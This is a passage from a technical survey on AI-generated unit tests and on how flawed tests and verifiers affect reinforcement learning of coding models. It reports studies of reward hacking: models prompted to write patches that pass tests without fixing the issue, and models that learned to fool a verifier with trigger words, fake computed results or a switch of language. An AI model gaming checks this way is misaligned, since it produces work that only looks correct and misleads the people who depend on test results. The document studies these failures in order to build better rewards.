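All three systems show candidate code or known faulty code to the model writing the tests, a practice that made tests worse in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments. In these systems, however, the expected outputs come from a trusted solution or a vote, so the model can use the code to find weak points without copying its mistakes into the test. A labeller who searches for bugs this way should put equal effort into both answers, since a bug is more likely to turn up in the program the labeller examines longer.

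### An audit of repository tests

Tests for repository patches miss bugs too, as in the SymPy example. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often such tests accept a patch that doesn't properly fix the issue.

Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two of its 12 projects. For each task, Rajan gave a model the issue, its tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran these patches in the task's own environment, then checked whether those that passed behaved differently from the reference fix. A text comparison first removed copies of the fix. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, to exclude unstable results, and once on each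 patch. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix.

| Model writing the patches | Differs on any input | Differs on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of tasks | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rates for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The tests didn't change, so the rate depends on how hard someone tries to get around them. A suite that seems adequate for one model's answers may be inadequate for a stronger model's.

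Comparing the patches with the reference proved essential. The audit's first version reported a rate of 28.6%, but three of the 14 tasks it flagged passed only with the real fix. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the reference excerpt, 31% of its passing patches were the reference fix, even though it had been told to avoid solving the issue. Some patches that differ from the reference may also be valid alternatives, so the last column is the safer measure.

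The models in this experiment were trying to cheat, so these rates don't show how often ordinary answers pass wrongly. Rajan studied that question with 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, and none had the same text as the reference fix. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the issue describes. No person labelled these cases, but a model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. That figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two models' reviews.

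Rajan also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write new tests to reject the bad patches. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference fix, 61.9% failed, so they would have rejected the correct solution. The faults included wrong import paths and an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour. A model judge didn't reliably detect such problems. When it labelled a test as blocking a bad patch, running the test confirmed this in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be decided. In one run it marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

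Running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong fix solves much of this problem. With that check, a later version of the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the agent's training data. But the check requires a reference fix, which a labeller comparing two patches for an open issue doesn't have.

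## Training models to write better tests

A useful test passes on a correct program and fails on a wrong one. Rajan ran generated tests on correct and wrong patches to decide which tests to keep. The same results can also serve as a reward for training a model to write more useful tests.

### What to reward

Rewarding only half of that requirement doesn't work. If a test earns the reward whenever correct code passes it, the model can write `assert True`, or test only ordinary cases that almost every program gets right. If a test earns the reward whenever a program fails it, the model can most easily earn it by writing a wrong expected output.

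The table shows both rewards for the five tests from the second-largest-value task, where answer A is correct and B and C are wrong. It also includes a sixth test, T6, which wrongly expects 5 for the list `[5]`.

| Test | Answers that pass | 1 if correct code passes | Number of programs that fail | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T4 | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
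| T5 (wrong) | B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| T6 (wrong) | none | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first reward is the same for T1 and T3, although only T3 exposes a bug. The second is highest for the two wrong tests. The last column comes from CURE, a training method that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*.

In CURE, one model writes several programs and several tests for each problem, and the results of running each program on each test form an outcome matrix. The objective is "reward precision", the probability that a correct program passes more of the generated tests than a wrong one. As in Sun and colleagues' analysis, adding tests brings this probability close to 1 only if the average vote is positive, so CURE trains the test writer to raise that average.

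To reward individual tests, CURE estimates each test's average vote from its column in the matrix, which leads to a simple rule:

$$R(\text{test}) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail it} & \text{if every correct program passes it} \\ -(\text{number of wrong programs that pass it}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T1 and T6 both earn zero because neither changes the order of two answers when a developer counts passed tests. Under PLUM's all-or-nothing rule, T6 would be much worse than T1 because T6 would disqualify every answer. A developer who uses that rule would need a reward that penalises T6.

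In an ablation with a 14-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues compared CURE's reward with a simpler one that only required correct programs to pass. Under the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. CURE's reward lowered these figures to 36.5% and 9.1%.

### Learning from official tests

CURE needs no reference solutions, but it does need official tests for each training problem as ground truth. A sampled program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The reward for writing programs also comes from the official tests, so in the main experiment the generated tests don't determine which programs are reinforced. The model's own failed programs help it learn to write better tests, because they show which mistakes a test should catch.

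The training set contained 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in per cent, before and after training. For the last column, the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests, and its answer was the program that passed the most tests.

| Starting model | Correct tests | Single program correct | Best of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 |
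| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 |

Training improved the tests far more than it improved the selection of programs. Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, gained 26 points in test accuracy but less than two in best-of-16 selection. It already wrote better programs than the other two models, so there was less to gain from choosing among its programs.

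Best-of-16 results depend on the quality of both the tests and the programs. To isolate the effect of the tests, the researchers used the trained 4B model to test programs written by other models. GPT-4o-mini's best-of-16 average was 48.3% with its own tests and 53.8% with the trained model's. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was only 1.8 points.

Training a 14B model with the 4B model's tests as the sole reward produced gains similar to those from official tests. A developer might therefore need official tests only to train the test writer, and could then train other models on problems that have none.

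### Training against a reference solution

Many datasets include a solution to each problem but few good tests. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) presents UTRL, which uses such solutions to train a test writer and a program writer against each other. Both start as copies of Qwen3-4B.

The test writer produces a suite of about 12 tests from the problem description. UTRL runs them on the reference solution and sets aside those that it fails. It then runs eight programs by the program writer on the remaining valid tests, and counts a program as caught if it fails at least one. The test writer's reward is

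$$r = 0.85 \cdot \frac{\text{programs caught}}{8} + 0.15 \cdot \frac{\text{valid tests}}{\max(\text{tests written},\ 12)}.$$

Without the 12 in the denominator, a suite with a single trivial test would get the maximum validity score. When Lee and colleagues removed it, the model ended up writing only a few trivial tests.

They also varied the weights in the reward. With all the weight on validity, 64% of the tests were valid, compared with 57% under the mixed reward and 50% with all the weight on catching programs. The mixed reward still led to the best choice of programs, about one point ahead of the validity-only reward. More than 40% of the mixed-reward model's tests were wrong, so it would be a poor match for a rule that requires a perfect score.

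After the test writer improves, the program writer trains to pass its valid tests, and then the test writer trains again on the harder programs. The share of programs caught fell from 0.63 to 0.38 when the program writer improved, then rose to 0.45 after the test writer trained again. A third round brought no notable improvement.

UTRL used 15,249 contest problems from TACO for training. The researchers evaluated each test writer on 945 other TACO problems by using its tests to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B for each problem. They also used the tests to rank 128 programs per problem and compared that ranking with the one from the official tests.

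| Test writer | Chosen program correct | Rank correlation with official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate official tests | 11.7% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| Official tests | 20.3% | – |

A single program was correct about 8% of the time, so UTRL's tests gave slightly more than half the gain that official tests did. Matching GPT-4.1 with a 4B model was impressive in 2025, but current models are far stronger than both.

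The program writer solved 15.3% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on official tests and under 12% for one trained on GPT-4o's tests. UTRL also used a reference solution to remove invalid tests during this training, which may account for part of its advantage over GPT-4o's tests.

With the same 7B starting model and 4,500 training problems, UTRL's tests selected a correct program 14.1% of the time and CURE's 9.7%. Their rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.58. CURE samples its tests separately, while UTRL writes a whole suite in one response, so each test can target a different case. This probably helps UTRL include the one hard test that a nearly correct program fails.

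When a problem has several right answers, using a reference solution to check tests can reward bad ones. Suppose the reference for the longest-word task returns `"cat"` for `["cat", "dog"]`. A test that expects `"cat"` is then valid, and UTRL counts an equally good program that returns `"dog"` as faulty. The reward would encourage the test writer to look for ties.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also trains two separate models, but lets the test writer read the program it is testing. This would be risky if one model did both jobs, because it could write trivial tests for its own programs and collect the reward for passing them. Giving the two models opposite rewards removes that incentive, but creates an incentive for the test writer to write wrong tests. Code-A1 therefore runs each test's input on the reference solution and replaces any wrong expected output with the solution's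 output, so the test writer can search the program for weak points without deciding what the right output is.

### Valid tests that choose little better

In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller test writer, with 0.6 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 questions with correct solutions. The reward, which doesn't involve wrong programs, subtracts points if the model's tests crash or fail on the correct solution. If the tests pass, it adds points for branch coverage, with extra weight on the last few branches and on complicated code.

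The table shows results on the stricter version of HumanEval. GPT-4o-mini's programs were correct 82.6% of the time without selection. CodeRM-8B is an older test-writing model trained on a larger model's examples.

| Test writer | Suites that pass on correct code | Checks per suite | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 34.5% | 4.4 | 83.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 32.8% | 7.2 | 86.5% |
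| CVeDRL-0.6B | 85.9% | 2.4 | 87.1% |

CVeDRL's suites passed on correct code more than twice as often as CodeRM's, but selecting programs with them yielded a correct one only 0.6 percentage points more often. This may be partly because CVeDRL's suites contain fewer checks, and a suite passes only if all its checks do. If errors were independent, the pass rates would imply that about 94% of CVeDRL's individual checks were correct and 86% of CodeRM's, a much smaller difference. On the stricter version of MBPP, selecting with CVeDRL's suites raised the share of correct programs from 71.3% to 76.9%, compared with 75.2% for CodeRM.

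The small model is still attractive because it takes little compute to run. The "20 times" speed-up in the paper's abstract refers to throughput per parameter, but the time per step did fall from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish correct solutions, and suggest adding mutants to the training. Another risk arises because CVeDRL is shown a program when it writes tests. In training that program is always correct, so the model can earn its reward by predicting what the code returns. If it did the same with a wrong program, it would write tests that expect the buggy output.

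Rewards based on coverage or mutants also take a long time to compute. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from the text of the source code and tests whether a new test will run successfully, cover more lines and kill more mutants. To get the training labels, they ran tests from open-source projects in Java, Python and Go, using a dataset of 22,285 examples.

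The best version, a fine-tuned 7B model, reached an average F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.59 before fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. On tests that newer models had written for other projects, it scored between 0.54 and 0.71. It estimated that 33% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the true 36%, but large errors in individual languages cancelled out in that total. It predicted 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%.

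Prediction took less than three hours, while building and running everything took days, so RM-RF could be useful for discarding poor tests before running the rest. Bruches and colleagues haven't used it as a reward in training or measured whether it helps to choose better programs. If it were used as a reward, a test-writing model could learn to exploit its prediction errors. Another weakness is that its labels count a test as correct if it passes on the project's current code, even if that code has a bug.

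### When programs and tests agree on a mistake

Most everyday prompts have no official tests or reference solutions to train on. Sol-Ver, the system in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, treats agreement between a model's programs and its tests as a sign that both are correct. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write about 103,000 problems, then programs and tests for them. If at least one program passed all the tests for a problem, they fine-tuned the model on that program and its tests. They then applied DPO, using programs that failed those tests as the rejected answers. To train test writing, they paired each accepted expected output with a different output the model had proposed for the same input.

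In the first round, only 45% of the examples had a program that passed all the generated tests, and the rest yielded no pairs. The researchers tried accepting any program that passed at least one test and had a higher pass rate than the rejected one. This doubled the number of pairs from about 12,500 to 25,500, but the model then scored 36.0% on MBPP, below both the 40.8% it scored when a perfect pass rate was required and the 38.6% it scored before training. Requiring a pass rate above 75% worked about as well as requiring a perfect one.

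Three rounds of the strict version gave these results, in per cent.

| Measure | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs correct | 38.6 → 41.0 | 18.2 → 27.2 |
| Expected outputs correct | 42.7 → 51.8 | 20.1 → 41.5 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 12.8 → 9.6 | 20.8 → 18.6 |

Some of the improvement is real. In one problem, the task is to convert a number of seconds into whole minutes. For 3,781 seconds, the expected output in the model's test was 3 after the first round of training, 61 after the second and 63, the correct answer, after the third. But half of the expected outputs for MBPP were still wrong at the end. The starting point was also very poor. Before training, using the model's own tests to choose among its programs had lowered its MBPP score from 38.6% to 35.0%.

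Sol-Ver's results also suggest that tests from different training rounds can share mistakes. On MBPP, only about half of the tests from each of the first two rounds were correct, but the two rounds agreed 75% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of consistency. If these figures cover the same tests, both rounds were wrong together at least a quarter of the time.

Joint training can reinforce such a mistake. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the second-largest task, five with B's bug and three correct, and the training method rewards the larger group. Under GRPO, each buggy program gets an advantage of about 0.77 and each correct one about −1.29, so the next batch will probably contain more buggy programs. If the method also rewards tests that the chosen group passes, T5 earns that reward and T3 doesn't, which moves the tests towards the same misreading.

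Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed a version of this problem in *ZeroCoder*. Their method uses a selection rule, such as CodeT's, to choose a group of programs from the outcome matrix, and rewards those programs. A test gets a reward if a program from the group passes it, plus a bonus for killing that program's mutants. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 34.7% on four coding benchmarks before training. Joint training on programs and tests raised this to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the selection rule. Training only the program writer, on a fixed set of the model's own tests, lowered it to 31.1%.

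The researchers checked the chosen programs against official tests and found that the share of wrong ones could rise during training. They call this selector drift, and attribute it to rules that assume a fixed level of reliability while the programs and tests keep changing. To counter it, they set aside ten problems with known solutions and tests. Before each training step, they tried 80 settings of a selection rule on these problems and used the best one. They also trained on the ten problems. The average rose to 42.2%, close to the result of training with official tests throughout. Without the mutant bonus it was 35.3%, so rewarding tests for catching bugs was still necessary even with the outside check.

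*CoSPlay* (2026) refines programs and tests together without training, and includes a step to break "spurious" links between them. It still evaluates both by how well they agree, so a misreading shared by most of the programs and tests could survive.

A check on ten problems can show that a selection rule has become unreliable, but it can show that the model has misread a particular prompt only if it includes that prompt. In the example with eight programs, one official test with a repeated maximum would reverse the scores, giving each correct program 1.29 and each buggy one −0.77.

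Even then, training can be only as good as the check. Suppose the official tests for the second-largest task contain no repeated maximum, so that A and B both count as correct and only C counts as wrong. Under CURE's rule, T3 earns −1, because B fails it and C passes it. T5, whose expected output is wrong, earns 0. Training would therefore teach the test writer to avoid T3, the only test that exposes B's bug.

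## What labelling errors do to the trained model

Training on labels from imperfect tests can work well or go badly wrong, depending on the pattern of errors as well as their rate. A model usually still improves when the errors are random, though more slowly, but it can learn to reproduce systematic errors in a test suite. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and from models that are small by current standards.

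### Random errors

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers to a prompt are wrong. The test suite accepts correct answers at rate TPR and wrong ones at rate FPR, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. *Rate or Fate?* derives how GRPO then changes $p$.

The average reward is $q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p$. GRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Correct answers therefore score $(\text{TPR} - q)/\text{std}(r)$ on average, and wrong ones $(\text{FPR} - q)/\text{std}(r)$. The $q$ terms cancel in the difference between these scores, which is $J/\text{std}(r)$, where $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$.

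To find the effect on $p$, write $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and $z$ is the number that training adjusts. Each sampled answer pushes $z$ by its score times a weight, which is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a correct one. Wrong answers make up a share $p$ of the samples, so the average push is $-p(1-p)$ times the gap. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives

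$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\text{std}(r)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the share stays where it is, and if $J$ is negative, it grows until every answer is wrong.

$J$ affects how fast the model learns. With the earlier made-up suite ($J = 0.7$), the equation gives 70% of the learning speed of a perfect suite when half of the answers are correct, but only 47% when a tenth are. Random errors therefore slow learning most on hard prompts, where few answers are correct.

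The derivation assumes that the suite's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. It also assumes small updates and fresh samples, and describes the average path, ignoring random variation in small groups. The model must already produce some correct answers, because nothing changes when $p$ is exactly 1. The equation leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, $p$ settles between 0 and 1, and the sign of $J$ determines whether it settles below or above the starting model's share of wrong answers.

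To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the official verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems before training.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
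| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy moved in the directions the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that every run with a positive $J$ will end at the same accuracy, but the noisy runs were still behind after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would catch up. The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

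In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that a larger model could tolerate a lot of random noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, using the pass rate as the reward. For each group of 16 answers, they reversed every pass and fail with a set probability. The table shows the average reward on 90 held-out problems late in training, as scored by the correct tests.

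| Groups reversed | Average reward | Difference from the clean run, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The average stayed within one point of the clean run at noise levels up to 20%, was about two points below it at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The intervals also include larger losses, such as nearly three points at 20%. At 50%, the reward averaged 0.355 and varied greatly between runs.

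Reversing a whole group reverses all of its GRPO scores. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average score is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the clean one, so 40% of the signal remains when $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and 20% when it is 0.4. Errors within a group seem to do more damage, perhaps because they scramble the order of the answers. At a 10% error rate, the final reward was 0.852 after flipping individual test results and 0.883 after flipping whole groups, though the first figure comes from only two runs.

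### Errors that repeat

Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up in training, so the errors tended to cancel out. This doesn't happen with a test suite, which accepts the same wrong program every time.

Suppose the suite for the second-largest-value task contains only T1, T2 and T4. It always accepts answer A, which is correct, and answer B, which is wrong because it doesn't remove duplicates. It always rejects answer C, which is also wrong. If the model writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, a third of its wrong answers pass and $J$ is 0.67. Training removes only C, because A and B earn the same reward every time. As C disappears, the share of wrong answers that pass rises to 100% and $J$ falls to zero. The theory of random errors, by contrast, predicts that both B and C will disappear.

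If A and B grew at the same rate, the model would end up writing A 25% of the time and B 75%. A's share could well be lower. According to the equations in *Rate or Fate?*, when several kinds of correct answer earn equal rewards, GRPO favours the one that was most common at the start. B passes the suite as a correct answer would, so B would get that advantage.

### Training on weak and strong tests

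*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures the effect of real false positives in an experiment whose main analyses were preregistered. One set of models was trained with rewards from MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other with rewards from EvalPlus's generated tests for the same problems, about 105 each. Everything else was the same, including the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the 250 training problems and the 400 training steps. Each set had five runs.

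On held-out problems, the models trained on the generated tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the original tests. The upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point margin set in advance. The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training but were not measurably more capable.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the generated ones. An audit of all 2,821 of these supposed false positives found that 47.6% of the programs were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed because of faults in the checking, such as a generated test that rejected correct code, broke the problem's input rules or ran out of time. Counting every disagreement as a missed bug would have given roughly twice the true number.

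The false positives didn't become more common during training. They also seem to predate training, because the untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model hadn't learned a particular trick. False positives didn't increase in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models either, although one comparison was too small to rule out an increase.

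The wrong programs were concentrated on particular problems, and a check that takes little compute could identify those problems in advance. Before training, the author sampled 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded later. A developer with a stricter suite for comparison could use the same check to decide which suites to repair first.

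The experiment covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. Training raised the MBPP score by less than three points under either set of tests, so there was little gain for bad rewards to reduce. A larger model that learns more during training could also learn more from the tests' mistakes.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

False negatives did measurable harm in a study of repository tasks. SWE-Gym is a collection of training tasks built from GitHub issues. Its original tests come from human projects, so its error rates don't apply to AI-written tests, but both kinds of test should mislead training in similar ways.

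Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examine every check in the tests that a fix has to make pass. If either model suspected a check was too strict, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. A check counted as faulty only if it rejected a fix the models judged reasonable.

Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. These tests were more common on tasks that seemed hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, they appeared in 74% of the tasks that the 9-billion-parameter starting model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding one missing requirement to the issue raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

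Zhang and colleagues also found that 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed the tests on the audited training tasks were false positives. This count is conservative because it excludes incomplete fixes and includes a patch only if a script showed that it had changed behaviour it should have left alone.

They then trained the model with GRPO on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets matched in difficulty. The table shows the share of held-out tasks the model solved in one attempt on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks.

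| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Individual runs from the two groups overlap on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across both benchmarks than any run on original tasks.

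Replacing the tasks that the model never solves didn't produce this gain. A group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no training signal, so the faulty never-solved tasks mostly wasted computing time. They made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups that gave a signal. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved were more harmful, making up 19.5% of the groups that gave a signal. One such task was to add a warning about an outdated feature. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required an exact sentence. Every answer in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original project's sentence passed. Training therefore rewarded those two for matching the wording, although four of the others failed only that test.

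Adding tests against false positives made no detectable difference to held-out scores, which changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The researchers turned scripts that had exposed bad patches into 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks. Training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points, but it fell by almost as much when they rescored patches from the earlier runs with the new tests, so the model had barely adapted to them.

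This is weak evidence that false positives are harmless. The new tests caught only a quarter of them, and the benchmarks' own tests can also accept bad patches, so the scores wouldn't show whether the model wrote fewer such patches. Zhang and colleagues mention that another project, Arctic-SWE, reported a gain from strengthening tests on 4,889 tasks, though from single runs.

### False positives that stop or reverse learning

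False positives did far more damage in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers they could check exactly. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built specific mistakes into the verifier and compared the results.

Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed improvement. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, because they could avoid the rejections by changing a habit unrelated to correctness.

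Accepting wrong answers had more varied effects. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off below that of the clean run. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy again levelled off. But when the word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy collapsed almost to zero.

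To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues took all the answers containing a trigger $t$ and averaged the scores they would have received under a perfect verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the GRPO score of answer $y$ under correct rewards. If $C(t)$ is positive, answers with the trigger are better than average. Rewarding a common trigger tended to make learning level off when $C(t)$ was positive and led to collapse when it was negative. Rare triggers with negative $C(t)$ usually disappeared before the model could learn them.

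The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final results. In one comparison, the researchers halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side of the right answer. Fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the final results were worse, probably because the rewards pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Why the findings differ

The models could learn very different things from the false positives in the two experiments. In the arithmetic task, one simple habit earned a reward on every prompt. In MBPP, each false positive was a bug in one program for one problem, and learning to make that bug wouldn't earn rewards on other problems. Most incorrect MBPP programs that pass the tests are also real attempts with much of the logic right, so reinforcing them probably teaches some useful programming along with the mistake. False positives could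 also erase about 70 points of improvement in the arithmetic task, but fewer than three in MBPP.

False negatives look harmless in the arithmetic task because the model can learn to avoid what gets correct answers rejected, such as English or a particular format. They look harmful in SWE-Gym, where the model can't learn to guess an unstated function name or the exact wording of a warning except by remembering the project. Training on SWE-Gym also lasted only 80 steps, too few to tell whether false negatives delayed learning or permanently limited it.

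AI-written tests could fit either case. A missed edge case in one suite resembles the MBPP errors. But if, for example, the test writer always expects `None` for an empty list when the prompt doesn't specify the return value, the same error appears across thousands of prompts, and the trained model would probably learn it. That may do little harm if the convention is reasonable, but the model could learn a common misunderstanding in the same way.

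### All-or-nothing and pass-rate rewards

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found no lasting benefit from rewarding the share of tests passed instead of using an all-or-nothing reward, under otherwise identical conditions. In theory, the partial credit should help on hard problems, because an all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal when no program in a group passes every test. The table shows the share of held-out problems solved by a single answer and by at least one of 16 answers. RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, compares each reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

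| Model and algorithm | One answer: all-or-nothing | One answer: pass rate | 16 answers: all-or-nothing | 16 answers: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

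In the first of these comparisons, the pass-rate reward did better early in training, but the advantage faded. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with pass rates and switching to all-or-nothing rewards a third of the way through training.

A higher pass rate doesn't reliably mean that a program is closer to being correct. In one problem, a program must compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the cells and divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests but became too slow on large grids. Another program used a better method but passed fewer tests because of a small logical error. With partial credit, the first program scored higher, although the second was easier to turn into a full solution.

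Li and colleagues studied 392 groups in which no program was fully correct. They applied one small training update to the model and checked whether it made a known correct program more likely. On average, the update barely increased that program's likelihood, because some answers in a group pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away. In 57% of the groups, at least one program with an unhelpful approach had a positive score while one that needed only a small repair had a negative score. A language model classified the programs, so this percentage is approximate.

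The comparison used tests that the researchers could largely trust, but partial credit has another use when the tests are generated. In the second-largest task, T5 is wrong, so no answer passes all five original tests and the model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. If the reward is instead the pass rate, which is 0.8 for A and B and 0.6 for C, GRPO gives A and B a score of 0.71 each and C −1.41. The model would then learn to avoid C's mistake, but it would also learn to make B's. Once T5 is corrected, both kinds of reward rank A first.

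The same problem affects preference labels. If one program passes 70% of the tests and another passes 20%, the first looks clearly better, but it may use a method that can never work. Requiring the chosen answer to have a high pass rate, as *ACECODER* does, reduces this risk.

### DPO and reward models

DPO and reward models learn from a fixed set of pairs, so the noise levels that RLVR tolerates don't directly apply to them. If a correct and a wrong program both pass, a rule based on test results drops the pair, so the missed bug isn't rewarded in that case. The harm comes from pairs with reversed labels and from pairs in which a wrong program is preferred to a worse one.

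For random reversals, the loss functions allow a rough estimate. Suppose the model ranks correct programs ahead of wrong ones by $m$ points, using either the reward model's score or the DPO score. A right label then pulls on the model with strength $\sigma(-m)$ and a reversed label with strength $\sigma(m)$. At a lead of 2 points these are 0.12 and 0.88, so one reversed label outweighs seven right ones. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed, the two pulls balance when

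$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

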